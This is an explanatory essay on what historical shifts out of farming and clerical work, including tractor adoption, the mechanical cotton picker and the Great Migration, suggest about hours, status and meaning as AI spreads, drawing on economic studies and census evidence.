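# What the Decline of Farm and Clerical Work Shows About Hours, Status and Meaning Under AI

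## The argument from history and how to test it

Structural change is the long-run movement of workers between broad sectors of an economy, above all from farming to industry and then to services. Every rich country has gone through it. In the United States, it moved most workers off the farm between the late nineteenth century and about 1970, and after 1980 computers began to shrink the share of people who work as clerks. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often find this record reassuring because farmers' children and grandchildren found other work. How reassuring it is depends on what happened to people's hours, status and feelings about their lives, and on whether AI resembles the earlier machines in the ways that mattered.

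Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a version of the argument on stage in October 2025. His interviewer, the newsletter founder Rowan Cheung, imagined telling a farmer of fifty years ago that something called the internet would create a billion desk jobs, and supposed that the farmer would not believe it (Cheung, 2025, *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more*). Altman replied that the farmer would also deny that these jobs were real work. Farming keeps people alive, so to the farmer, well-fed people at desks are "playing a game to fill your time and your need to feel important". Altman's own job still feels real and satisfying to him, so he suggested that the jobs of the future may look like games to us while the people who hold them still find plenty of meaning in their lives. He called this a bet on "human drives being what they are".

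Some of the coverage misreported the exchange. *Sam Altman* (Shein, 2025) attributed to Altman Cheung's remark that the internet made its jobs out of nothing. Much of the angry reaction also treated "not real work" as Altman's own judgment of office jobs, though he had attributed that view to the farmer. Cheung was objecting that the internet added jobs, whereas AI may hit the jobs of a billion knowledge workers before any new ones appear. Altman agreed that this worried him and added that a fast transition might change the social contract a great deal.

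His argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that people whom machines free from necessary work will keep filling their days with something like a job, whereas John Maynard Keynes in 1930 forecast a fifteen-hour week. The second is that the people around those who hold the new occupations will respect them, whatever an ancestor would have thought. The third is that an activity can feel meaningful when hardly anyone needs it done. The farmer's scorn establishes none of these, though it does show that an outsider can misjudge how a job feels to the person doing it. The story also leaves out anyone who loses a farm.

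A farmer from 1900 would be a better choice for the comparison. Fifty years before the interview was 1975, when a farmer would have had few colleagues left and would have known many people with desk jobs.

### Two transitions in numbers

In 1880, 41 percent of US workers were farmers or farm laborers, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2024), a policy forum. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) also gives 41 percent, but for 1900, followed by 21.5 percent for 1930, 16 percent for 1945, 4 percent for 1970 and 1.9 percent for 2000. The two series most likely count different people, one by occupation and the other by employment in agriculture, so the matching figures don't show that the share held steady from 1880 to 1900. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910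 and 2000*, which counts by occupation, puts farmers and farm laborers together at 33 percent of workers in 1910. The decline is clear despite these differences, and by 2022 farms provided 2.6 million full-time and part-time jobs, or 1.2 percent of the total, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023).

Farm employment also fell in other countries, but at different times. In England and Wales, farming and fishing employed 20 percent of workers as early as 1841 and less than 1 percent in 2011, according to the Office for National Statistics (2015). In France, the share including forestry and fishing was 51.4 percent in 1856 and still 43.2 percent in 1906. The Centre d'études et de la prospective, a research unit of the French agriculture ministry, puts farm employment alone at 8 percent in 1980 and 2 percent in 2010. The 1841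 figure for England and Wales predates the tractor by about half a century, so field machinery cannot fully explain why people leave the land.

Clerks and similar workers rose from 5.2 percent of US employment in 1910 to 19.3 percent in 1980, then slipped to 17.4 percent in 2000. British clerks rose from about 4 percent of the working population around 1900 to almost 13 percent in 1961. The number of American clerical workers still grew by nearly four million between 1980 and 2000, but total employment grew faster, so a falling share does not prove that anyone lost a job.

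More recent figures use a category called office and administrative support, which leaves out cashiers, so they can be compared with each other but not with the older ones. The category's share of total employment was 12.2 percent in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023*, 2024) and 11.4 percent in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*, 2026).

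### Hours, status and wellbeing

Hours can easily mislead, though they look like the simplest of the three outcomes to measure. The usual figure is the number of hours an employed person works in a week. An annual figure also accounts for holidays, sick leave and months without a job, and a lifetime figure accounts for the years before the first job and after the last as well. Suppose one person works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year from age 18 to 65, and another works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from 22 to 62. Their working weeks are identical, but the first person works about 90,000 hours over a lifetime and the second about 74,000.

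Average hours also depend on who is counted. When married women take paid jobs, hours per adult rise even if no worker's week gets longer. Time no longer spent on a job does not always become free time, so economists divide waking time into market work (paid), home production (unpaid work for one's own household) and leisure (the rest). These categories are hard to apply to farms, because a family that raises hogs, sells most of them and eats the rest is doing market work and home production at once.

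Status has at least three measures, and they can move in opposite directions. Occupational prestige is the standing the public gives an occupation in surveys, usually by rating a list of job titles. Occupational rank is an occupation's place in an ordering by its workers' pay or schooling, which researchers can calculate from census records without an opinion survey. Self-placement is where people put themselves on a ladder that an interviewer shows them to represent society. A clerk's job might keep its prestige but fall in rank because people in other occupations have stayed in school longer. Rank is also a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others, so new occupations can change who ranks above whom but cannot raise everyone's rank. Altman's farmer is not relevant here because status is a comparison among people alive at the same time. A marketer's status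 does not depend on what someone in 1900 would have thought of the job.

The distinctions matter even more for wellbeing. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Momentary feelings are what people report about particular parts of a day, such as how tired or happy they were while driving to work. Meaning is the sense that an activity or a life has purpose. Surveys ask about it separately because an activity, perhaps milking cows at five in the morning, can score low on pleasure and high on purpose. Altman's prediction was about meaning, so he could be right about that and wrong about life satisfaction, or the reverse. Regular surveys of wellbeing began only around the middle of the twentieth century, when most of the American movement off the farm was over, so much of the evidence for that case has to be indirect.

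### Incumbents and new cohorts

An incumbent is a worker already in an occupation when the machine that replaces its tasks arrives. A new cohort is the people who reach working age afterwards and can choose other work. Altman compares a farmer, who was an incumbent, with himself, a member of a much later cohort. Altman's contentment is not evidence of what happened to the farmer.

Census totals cannot show whether farmers lost their farms or worked until retirement while their children moved to town. Either could explain a fall in farmers from 40 percent of workers to 20. The French historian Philippe Ariès, quoted by the Centre d'études et de la prospective, described a gentler path, in which country people took minor posts in the public service, lived in small towns, and became settled city dwellers only after two or three generations.

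Rough arithmetic can help show whether farming shrank because young people stayed out of it or because working farmers left. Suppose people farm for about forty years. If no young person took up farming, retirement would remove about one farmer in forty each year, or 2.5 percent. The figures of Dimitri and colleagues imply that the farm share of the American workforce shrank by about 2 percent of itself a year between 1900 and 1930. Young people choosing other work could account for all of that, especially since the total workforce was growing. Between 1945 and 1970 the share shrank by more than 5 percent a year, and growth in the rest of the workforce explains only one or two percentage points of that. In France the number of people working on farms fell from 6.2 million in 1955 to 3.8 million in 1970, a little over 3 percent a year. Either these farmers were old and retiring in large numbers,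 or many people gave up farming in mid-career, and probably both happened.

The same calculation for American office work gives about half a percent a year between 1980 and 2000, well within what retirement could absorb, and more than 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Two years of data are thin evidence, but the recent rate is higher than retirement could absorb.

Researchers trace what became of particular people with linked census data, which match records of the same person across two or more censuses. For example, they take a farmer from the 1910 census and search the 1920 census for a man with the same name and birthplace who is ten years older. A match shows whether he still farms, what other work he does and where he lives. Repeating this for thousands of people, in places that got a machine early and places that got it late, lets researchers compare existing workers who faced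 the machine with similar workers who did not. Common names produce false matches, and the method tends to lose women who change their surname at marriage and people who die or emigrate. The United States also keeps names in its census confidential for 72 years, so the latest census available is from 1950, which is late enough to study tractors and telephone exchanges but much too early for office computers.

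### Four tests for carrying a case over to AI

The past cases are relevant to AI to the extent that four conditions are similar in both periods: whether other work was available, how fast the change came, who received the gains, and whether the economy still needed human labor somewhere.

Other work was certainly available over the century as a whole. Between 1910 and 2000, farming's share of American employment fell by some 32 percentage points, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.4 to 23.3 percent, service workers outside private households from 3.5 to 13 percent, and managers and proprietors from 6.5 to 14.2 percent. It is harder to establish whether workers left before or after machines arrived, and the order matters a good deal. In the French department of Aveyron, the ministry's historians note, people began leaving the land in earnest around 1905 and farmers bought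 machines directly afterwards. A mechanical reaper was poor value while labor was cheap. Jobs elsewhere had drawn people away before machines took over their work, whereas Cheung worries that with AI the machines will come first.

Recent experience is a poor guide to how fast a labor market can change. Deming, Ong and Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, measured changes in the mix of US occupations since 1880 and found the years from 1990 to 2017 less disruptive than any earlier period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019) describes a similar index, the share of workers who would have to be in a different major occupational group for the mix to match that of ten years before. It was 4.4 percent in 1900, 8.0 percent in 1970 and 4.3 percent in 2015. Even at its peak, the change over a decade was equivalent to moving about one worker in twelve to a different group.

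Slow adoption helped to keep the numbers down. In Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, the economist David Deming recalls that electric lighting had reached only 3 percent of American homes in 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's light bulb. Factories got half of their mechanical drive from electricity only in the early 1920s, because owners first had to rebuild them. Deming inferred from such precedents that AI might take another four decades to spread. That forecast was too slow for individual use, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, under three years after its release. Firms take longer to reorganize around AI than people take to open an account, but they don't have to rebuild their premises as factory owners did.

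The gains from mechanized farming went partly to consumers, as food took a shrinking share of household budgets. Farm households, which had once earned less than the national average, earned nearly $8,000 more than it in 2002, much of it from jobs off the farm. But the number of farms had fallen by 63 percent since 1900, and the farm average leaves out the families who sold up or lost their tenancies. Those families gained to the extent that they bought cheaper food and found better wages elsewhere, and people can find better wages elsewhere only while employers want to hire them.

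Deming argues that employers will keep wanting to hire people because human wants grow with income. Americans live decades longer than they did in 1900, yet they raised health spending from 5 percent of national income in 1960 to more than 17 percent. Wants do grow, but they keep people in work only if people remain the cheapest or the preferred means of satisfying them. American farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900 and 3 million horses and mules in 1960. Demand for hauling and ploughing had not collapsed over those years, but tractors and trucks met it at lower cost, and there was no other work for the horses. Full automation, in which machines can do nearly every task at lower cost than people, including newly invented tasks, would put human workers in much the same position in the labor market. Unlike horses, people can own machines or tax those who do, so the less the economy needs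 human labor, the more it matters who receives the gains.

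## Tractors and the movement off American farms, 1910 to 1960

The number of workers farms need equals the amount of food sold divided by output per worker. Suppose new machines double output per worker, while cheaper food and a growing population raise the amount sold by 20 percent. Farms then need 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times as many workers, a fall of 40 percent. Farm employment would stay the same only if the amount sold also doubled.

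Food sales seldom grow that fast, because households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. The same machines would have added jobs in an industry whose customers wanted far more of its product. If food sales had grown by 150 percent, farms would have needed 25 percent more workers.

This arithmetic applies to a whole market but may not hold for a single county. A county that mechanizes early can double its sales by taking buyers from counties that do not, and so keep all its workers while farms elsewhere lose theirs. Most evidence on individual farm workers comes from comparing counties, so it can show who gained or lost from local mechanization but cannot measure the national effect.

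### The spread of the tractor

The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow but could not work between rows of growing plants. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. The Bull of 1913 was small and agile, Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the Farmall of 1924 could cultivate row crops such as corn. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tires on its new models in 1932, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had them.

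| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor, United States (%) | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 46.9 | 72.3 |
| Farms with a tractor, Iowa, Kansas and neighboring states (%) | 8.4 | 26.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 88.0 |
| Farms with a tractor, Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi (%) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power, United States (%) | 10.8 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 96.6 (1960) |

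The last row of these figures from Olmstead and Rhode is much higher than the first because large farms bought tractors first. In 1940 fewer than one farm in four had a tractor, yet tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power. About four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. The South lagged by a generation, in part because cotton farmers still needed many people to pick the crop by hand.

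Estimating the labor that tractors saved requires comparing actual farms with farms that had kept their horses. Officials at the US Department of Agriculture calculated that in 1944 tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care, compared with 1917 to 1921. The calculation is harder for later years because the combines, corn pickers and hay balers that spread after 1944 relied on tractor power. Olmstead and Rhode credited the tractor with three-quarters of the labor saved before harvest and none of the labor saved during it. Adding the further fall in animal care, they estimated that tractors saved another 1.74 billion hours a year by 1959.

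The two savings total 3.44 billion hours a year, the work of about 1.72 million people. That is 27 percent of the decline in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. Their more generous assumptions, which credit the tractor with all the labor saved before harvest and a quarter of the labor saved during it, would raise the share to about 35 percent. Most of the decline therefore had other causes, including other machines, better seed and fertilizer, and jobs that paid more than farming. The economists Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke argue that in this period the pull of jobs elsewhere outweighed the push of changes on the farm.

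Tractors also added to the food supply. A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. Feeding horses and mules, on and off the farm, took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow products for sale. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra output almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. Farm families without tractors could thus lose income because other farmers had bought them.

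Farmers who bought tractors often wanted to depend less on hired help. Plowing and planting have to happen within a few weeks, and extra workers were hard to find at short notice. Department of Agriculture studies found that one of the tractor's main attractions was letting a family finish this work on time by itself.

### Hired workers and farm operators

Hired workers were therefore the most likely to lose their jobs. In a doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Labor Economics*, French (2022) used linked census data to trace what became of them. French looked in the 1920 census for men who had been aged 25 to 55 and working in farming in 1910. French measured mechanization by the growth in the value of farm equipment per acre in each man's home county over the decade.

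If farmers bought machines to replace workers who had already left for factories, a direct comparison of counties would make the machines look like the cause of the departures. French therefore needed an instrument, something that led farmers in some counties to buy more machinery but did not otherwise affect whether workers left. Tractors and the wide implements they pull work badly on uneven ground, so French used the ruggedness of the land, measured by how much the elevation of a county's best farmland changes over distances of about ten meters.

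Two checks support this choice. In 1900, before tractors, output per farm worker was no lower in rugged counties than in smooth ones with similar soil, water and climate, but by 1920 it was about 3 percent lower for each standard deviation of ruggedness. The machinery that ruggedness predicts also had no detectable effect on whether white-collar workers and nonfarm laborers changed occupation, so a general difference between rugged and smooth places probably does not explain the results for farm workers.

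French estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in equipment growth made a hired worker 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave farming by 1920. That increase is roughly the gap between an average county and one that mechanized faster than five counties in six. About half of all hired workers left during the decade. For farm operators and the relatives who worked with them, the estimated effect was 2.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By French's rough calculation, machines account for at most 9 percent of all departures from farming between 1910 and 1920.

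Most of the men who left moved into better-paid occupations. On average, hired workers who had left farming by 1920 were in occupations that paid $1,046 a year at 1940 wages, compared with $777 for all hired workers, including those who stayed. But the new occupations of men who left the faster-mechanizing counties paid about 10 percent less than those of other hired workers who had left, though the statistical support for this estimate is weak. Among the smaller group whom French could trace to 1940 and who had jobs, men from the faster-mechanizing counties earned about a third less than the others who had left, again with a wide margin of error. Hired workers as a whole did no worse in the faster-mechanizing counties than elsewhere, and they were just as likely to have a job.

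Crowding is a likelier explanation for the pay gap between displaced men and those who left by choice than a difference in ability. Mechanization did not make men more likely to move to another county, so displaced workers competed for the same local jobs. When French valued each occupation at its national pay instead of its local pay, the gap shrank by nearly three-quarters. The displaced men may also have been less capable, though the two groups were equally literate.

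Farm operators gained in the counties that mechanized faster. Output per farm worker there in 1940, after subtracting rent and equipment costs, was worth $222 a year more, against an average of $598. This is a county average, so it does not show how the gain was spread among farmers, and it leaves out changes in the value of the land and equipment they already owned.

The effects reached the next generation. French looked in the 1940 census for men who had been 12 or younger in 1910 and had lived with a father who worked in farming. Among those with nonfarm jobs, sons of farm operators from the faster-mechanizing counties earned about 17 percent more than sons of operators elsewhere. Sons of men who had left farming by 1920 earned about 24 percent less if the father had left a faster-mechanizing county, though this estimate is less certain. Sons of hired workers as a whole showed no difference.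 Schooling may explain part of the advantage for operators' sons, who stayed in school about half a year longer in the faster-mechanizing counties.

French weighed the losses against the gains by simulating 30,000 working lives in a model of the whole economy, with and without the new machinery. Over their lifetimes, 84 percent of people were better off with the machinery and 16 percent were worse off, and the losses came to 11 percent of the gains. The 16 percent is a share of all workers, at a time when about three men in ten worked in farming.

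The figure is rough. The model matches the rate at which hired workers left the land but misses other targets badly. For example, 30 percent of men held skilled nonfarm jobs in the 1910 data, compared with 82 percent in the model. The model also uses a fixed cost of changing occupation to represent everything besides pay that people lose when they leave farming, from neighbors to the meaning they found in the work.

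### Adults and boys in the Midwest

Another dissertation, Eisner's *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy* (2021), followed men from Midwestern states for longer, from 1910 to 1930 and from 1910 to 1940. Early tractors rode low and had wheels a fixed distance apart, so they could do 77 percent of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat but only 38 percent of those in growing row crops. Counties with more of their farmland in wheat, rye and hay in 1910 later bought more tractors, and Eisner used this crop share as an instrument for tractor adoption. He then compared people in farming with other residents of the same county, which removes any influence that affected everyone there equally.

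For each additional tractor per 100 acres of farmland, men who had worked in farming in 1910 were 15.7 percentage points less likely than their neighbors to have a job in 1930, and 19 points more likely to be neither working nor looking for work. By 1940 the gaps had narrowed to 3.9 and 4.4 points.

A difference of one tractor per 100 acres is very large. A county with ten percentage points more of its farmland in small grains had only about 0.026 more tractors per 100 acres by 1930, and a difference of that size corresponds to an employment gap of about 0.4 points in 1930.

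By contrast, boys under 18 who lived on a farm in 1910 were 38 percentage points more likely to work in farming in 1930, and 33 points more likely in 1940, for each additional tractor per 100 acres. By 1940 they were also about 8 points less likely to have moved to another county and 15 points less likely to have had any high-school education.

Eisner concludes that tractors changed the skills that farming required, and that young workers learned the new ones while older workers could not. Oral histories from Minnesota offer some support. One speaker recalled that asking an older farmer for a cash-flow statement "just paralyzed him". But the interviews date from the 1980s, and trouble with bank paperwork is weak evidence that older farmers could not learn to drive a Fordson tractor. A simpler explanation would be that the tractor counties took sales from other counties, and so had work for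 their own young people even as national farm employment fell.

Eisner's causal claim is less secure than French's. Eisner uses the shares of land in wheat, rye and hay as three separate instruments, which should give similar estimates but often conflict. Eisner also ran the analysis on men linked from 1900 to 1910, before tractors could have mattered, and found that the future tractor counties already differed in employment and labor force status. Grain prices also collapsed after 1920, and a slump that hit grain farmers in particular could have put them out of work without any tractors. Comparing them with their nonfarm neighbors would not remove the slump's effect.

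### Where the two studies conflict

Both dissertations found that mechanization hurt some adults who were already working in farming, and neither found that it made them more likely to move away. In French's study, displaced workers found other jobs that paid less than they might have expected, while in Eisner's, many stopped working. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the 1920 census followed a wartime boom and the 1930 census followed a decade of low farm prices.

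Age may explain more, since a man of 45 in 1910 was 65 in 1930. Eisner does not separate hired workers from farm owners, so those counted as out of the labor force include both laborers who could not find a job and owners who retired early on the rent from their land. Men who had worked in farming in tractor counties were more likely than their neighbors to have income other than wages in 1940. Some of the apparent damage to incumbents could therefore be early retirement by the farm operators who, in French's results, gained from the machines.

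The results for sons also seem to conflict. French found that operators' sons in the faster-mechanizing counties earned more, while Eisner found that farm boys in tractor counties had lower wages as adults. But French measured wages only for sons who had left farming, and Eisner's sample includes many who stayed and earned farm profit, which the census did not count as wages. The disagreement about schooling is harder to explain, though the two studies cover different regions and use different comparison groups, and French's estimate is imprecise.

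An earlier paper by the same economist, *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (Eisner 2019), reported much more movement. For each farm resident of 1910 whose livelihood was exposed to tractors, 0.4 farm residents had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. These figures appear to come from county totals, and a county's farm population can fall when old residents die and fewer newcomers replace them, or when families quit farming but stay in the county. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the linked records do not support the idea that tractors drove large numbers of Midwestern farm families to distant cities.

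### New cohorts and schooling

Neither dissertation follows workers past 1940 or measures how much of the decline in farming came from people who never took it up. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) measured that share across countries in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* and attributed nearly half of the global decline in farm employment to new cohorts entering the labor market.

The working-paper version, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), sets out the calculation, which uses successive censuses and surveys of men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries to follow men born in the same year as they grew older. In Brazil, men in every cohort left farming in large numbers during their working lives. In Indonesia, the share of a cohort in farming did not decline steadily as it aged, and the national share fell because each new cohort contained fewer farmers than the one before.

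Across the 52 countries, the share of men in farming fell by an average of 2.11 percent a year. Within a birth cohort it fell by 0.92 percent a year, and new cohorts account for the remaining 56 percent of the decline. That figure overstates the role of new cohorts. Changing occupation is harder at 55 than at 25, so some older men stay in farming because of their age rather than when they were born. When Porzio and colleagues allowed for age, the contribution of new cohorts fell to 38 percent.

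On that second estimate, more than half of the decline came from men who left farming in mid-career, rather than from older farmers retiring while their children chose other work. The calculation does not show whether the men who left in mid-career were forced out or left for better work.

Porzio and colleagues trace the difference between cohorts largely to schooling. A cohort with one more year of schooling on average has about 10 percent less farm employment than it would otherwise have had. The cause could run the other way, since young people who expect to find work in town have a reason to stay in school, so the economists looked for events that changed schooling for other reasons. In Mozambique, the war of independence from 1964 to 1975 disrupted the schools, and children who should have started school in those years were more likely to become farmers than the earlier trend would predict.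 After independence the new government expanded education, and the trend turned the other way. In Indonesia, the cohorts that benefited most from a school-building program were less likely to farm.

Porzio and colleagues estimate that growth in human capital, meaning people's skills and education, would have accounted for about 40 percent of the decline in farm employment if prices and wages had stayed fixed. But when educated young people avoid farming, food becomes scarcer and farm wages rise, which keeps other people on the land. Including this effect lowers the contribution to about 20 percent. They also estimate that about half of the growth in human capital was itself a response to the shrinking need for farm labor.

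American farm children came of age during an unusually rapid expansion of education. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about a tenth in 1910 to about half in 1940, a change that historians call the high-school movement. A diploma gave farm children access to office and sales jobs. The economists Caselli and Coleman argued in 2001 that better education had reduced the supply of farm workers in the United States, and Porzio and colleagues tested that idea globally. The farm boys in Eisner's study are a partial exception, as those in tractor counties got less high-school education and stayed in farming. Most of them had passed high-school age before the expansion was far along, and work was available on nearby farms.

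### When other jobs were scarce

Education and higher wages can draw people off the land only while other employers are hiring. In the Great Depression of the 1930s many were not, and the economists Boone and Wilse-Samson describe a return to farms. They also studied how the Depression's effect differed between regions with more and less mechanized agriculture. A difference is likely, because a family that farms with horses and hand tools can put a returning son to work and feed him from its own fields, while a family with a tractor has less for him to do.

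Farms can also give some work to almost anyone in a household, including children, grandparents and mothers of infants, which few other employers do. Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie found that employment rates fell as farming shrank in 48 mostly developing economies. Men aged 25 to 59 may have been an exception, because their average employment rate stayed high and roughly constant in the sample of Porzio and colleagues. If both findings hold, the fall came mainly among women, the young and the old. Teenagers who stayed in school instead of weeding fields probably benefited, but women who wanted paid work and could not find it near home were worse off.

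## Cotton pickers, the mechanical harvester and the Great Migration

Planters in the cotton South had spent decades making it hard for Black farm workers to leave. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South anyway in the Great Migration, mostly for cities in the North and West. Over the same period, planters replaced mules with tractors and hand pickers with machines. Economists disagree about how much the machines caused the departures and how much the departures led planters to buy machines. The answer matters for judging the outcome because people whose work had disappeared may not have had a choice, unlike those who left for better jobs.

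### The sharecropping order

A sharecropping family worked a plot of a planter's land. The planter usually supplied a house, tools, seed and credit, and kept part of the crop as payment. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, calculate that in the 1920s sharecroppers ran 45 percent of Black-operated farms, while owners ran 66 percent of white-operated farms.

Southern laws helped planters keep their workers. They barred planters from hiring one another's workers and made it an offense to be both jobless and homeless. By 1900 most Southern states had also taken the vote from Black citizens through poll taxes and literacy tests. Planters threatened their workers with violence, but they also competed for tenants by offering protection from other white people's violence. Historians still dispute how much all this kept people from leaving.

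In Hornbeck and Naidu's model, a Black worker would stay on a plantation for a wage of *w* − *a* − *m*, where *w* is the wage available in the North, *a* is the value of the planter's protection and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over the years after the move. Suppose a Northern job pays $100 a month, protection is worth $15 and moving costs the equivalent of $25. The planter can then keep the worker for $60. If the value of protection and the cost of moving both fall by half, the planter has to pay $80.

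Planters had little reason to buy machines because labor was cheap and cotton needed many workers twice a year, for weeding in early summer and for picking in the fall. Tractors could plow and plant, but planters who needed whole families for the harvest kept them under contract all year, so saving their labor in spring was worth little. A mechanical picker came on the market in 1948, but many planters still needed people to weed until chemical weedkillers replaced them in the late 1950s.

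### The flood of 1927

When the Mississippi River flooded in 1927, twenty years before the picker, planters tried to stop their workers from leaving. The river broke its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and local planters in effect controlled the camps. Guards forced men to work on the levees and beat some who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have "their" laborers sent back. By then both *a* and *m* had fallen, because few Black workers could still believe in a planter's protection, and the flood had already forced many of them from home, which made it easier to keep going.

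Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with dry ones in the same state that had looked similar before the 1927 flood. Their 163 counties, in the three worst-hit states and Tennessee, all grew cotton and had sizable Black populations. In a fully flooded county, the Black share of the population fell by about 14 percent between 1920 and 1930 relative to a dry county, and it was still lower in 1950. In linked census data, Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have left their county by 1930, and 18 points more likely to have left their state. White residents were no more likely to leave.

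Farming in the flooded counties then changed over several decades. By 1940 the value of their farm equipment had grown about 46 percent more than in dry counties, after adjusting for soil, terrain and location. By 1970 their average farm size had roughly doubled relative to dry counties. Replacing flood losses cannot explain the growth in equipment, because the gap widened over time instead of closing. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not change in this way.

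The total population of the flooded counties barely changed, however, because white newcomers took the place of many who had left. The flood mainly deprived planters of workers they could keep for less than the going wage. Planters do not seem to have wanted to mechanize. They had tried hard to stop the departures, and land values did not jump after the flood, although they should have if buyers expected the new methods to be more profitable. The estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less reliable than the early ones, because by then the counties could have diverged for many other reasons.

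### Push, pull and the mechanical picker

International Harvester began commercial production of a cotton picker in April 1948. Its rotating, barbed spindles pulled the cotton out of the open pod. Growers in California and Arizona, who had large, flat fields and dry weather, adopted it immediately. In 1949 a pound of cotton there cost 6.9 cents to harvest by machine and 13.1 cents by hand. In the Southeast, machine picking cost slightly more than hand picking that year and did not become consistently cheaper until 1961.

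People who lived through the change gave opposite accounts of it. "That was the time we was told to leave the farm," recalled Mae Bertha Carter, a farm worker. Jere Nash, who founded a farm machinery dealership in the Delta, maintained that the mechanical picker had replaced workers who had already left. In 1986 the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev sided with Nash, attributing 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages, the "pull", and 21 percent to cheaper machines, the "push". The historian Donald Holley later used a similar method and put the split at 60 to 40.

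Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, report that pay per pound of cotton picked fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964. Daily earnings probably fell by less, because yields rose by 81 percent and a picker can fill a sack faster in a denser field. Even so, falling pay suggests that growers' need for pickers was shrinking faster than the supply. If factories had drawn pickers away, growers would have had to raise pay to keep the rest.

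Grove and Heinicke then used yearly data for 12 states to estimate how much each cause contributed. They left out Texas and Oklahoma, where growers used a different kind of machine. The amount of cotton that people picked by hand in these 12 states fell by about 9 percent a year, or roughly three-quarters over the period. Earlier studies had counted only cash wages, but Grove and Heinicke measured the full cost of hand labor, including the housing, meals and transport that growers provided. They also added causes that the push-pull debate had left out, such as the price of cotton and federal programs that paid growers to plant less of it.

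The results depend on the method. The figures below are percentages of the average yearly decline in hand picking. A minus sign means the factor appears to have slowed the decline.

| Method | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton price | Higher wages outside farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand, with crop yields affecting both | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply and demand, with crop yields affecting supply only | 10 | 4 | 26 |
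| Single equation | 56 | 9 | −7 |
| Single equation, allowing for national shocks in each year | 65 | 17 | −4 |
| Supply and demand, with responses to pay taken from other studies | 32 | 13 | 10 |

The second row copies Peterson and Kislev's approach and shows how they reached their answer. It attributes about three-quarters of the explained decline to outside wages (pull) and one-quarter to machines (push). But the two together explain only 36 percent of the decline, so outside wages account for roughly a quarter of the whole. The approach also assumes that a heavier crop does not make growers want more pickers, which is hard to believe.

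Grove and Heinicke prefer the first row and the single-equation results, but both have problems. The first row rests on an estimate that a 10 percent rise in picking pay would reduce growers' demand for pickers by only 0.3 percent. If that were true, pickers leaving for factories would have had almost no effect on the amount picked by hand, so the method can attribute very little of the decline to the pull of factory jobs. The single equation implies that better factory wages kept people in the cotton fields, probably because factory wages and cotton yields were high in the same states and the method could not separate their effects. The last row avoids both faults. In it, machines are still the largest of the three causes, but they account for about a third of the decline instead of half or more.

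Government policy also reduced the work available to cotton pickers. The Soil Bank program paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton, and in 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the cotton acreage planted two years before. During the program's four years, people picked at least 14 percent less cotton by hand than the other factors would predict. Grove and Heinicke could measure the program only by whether it was running in a given year, so this figure may include the effects of other events in those years. They tested several other possible causes but found no likely one.

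The Great Migration began more than thirty years before the mechanical picker went on sale, so the machine cannot explain all of it. Heinicke estimated elsewhere that the machine alone accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s. Some displaced workers stayed, moved to a nearby town, or left only years later.

### The end of the bracero program

On December 31, 1964, the United States ended the bracero agreements, which had brought almost half a million Mexican workers a year to American farms for seasonal work. The Kennedy administration had argued that the program held down the pay of American farm workers. If so, ending it should have raised their pay. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested this with records they gathered from government and presidential archives on how many braceros worked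 in each state.

They measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its seasonal farm workers in 1955, then compared how wages and employment changed after 1964 in more and less exposed states. In a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the seasonal workforce, their model predicts that farm wages would rise by about 12 percent if growers changed nothing else, and by about 3 percent if growers bought more of the kind of equipment they already used.

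The model predicts that wages won't rise if growers can switch to a different technology. Suppose picking tomatoes by hand and by machine cost the same when pickers earn $1.50 an hour. When pickers become scarce, any higher wage makes the machine cheaper, so growers move fields to the machine until the remaining pickers are enough, and the wage stays at $1.50.

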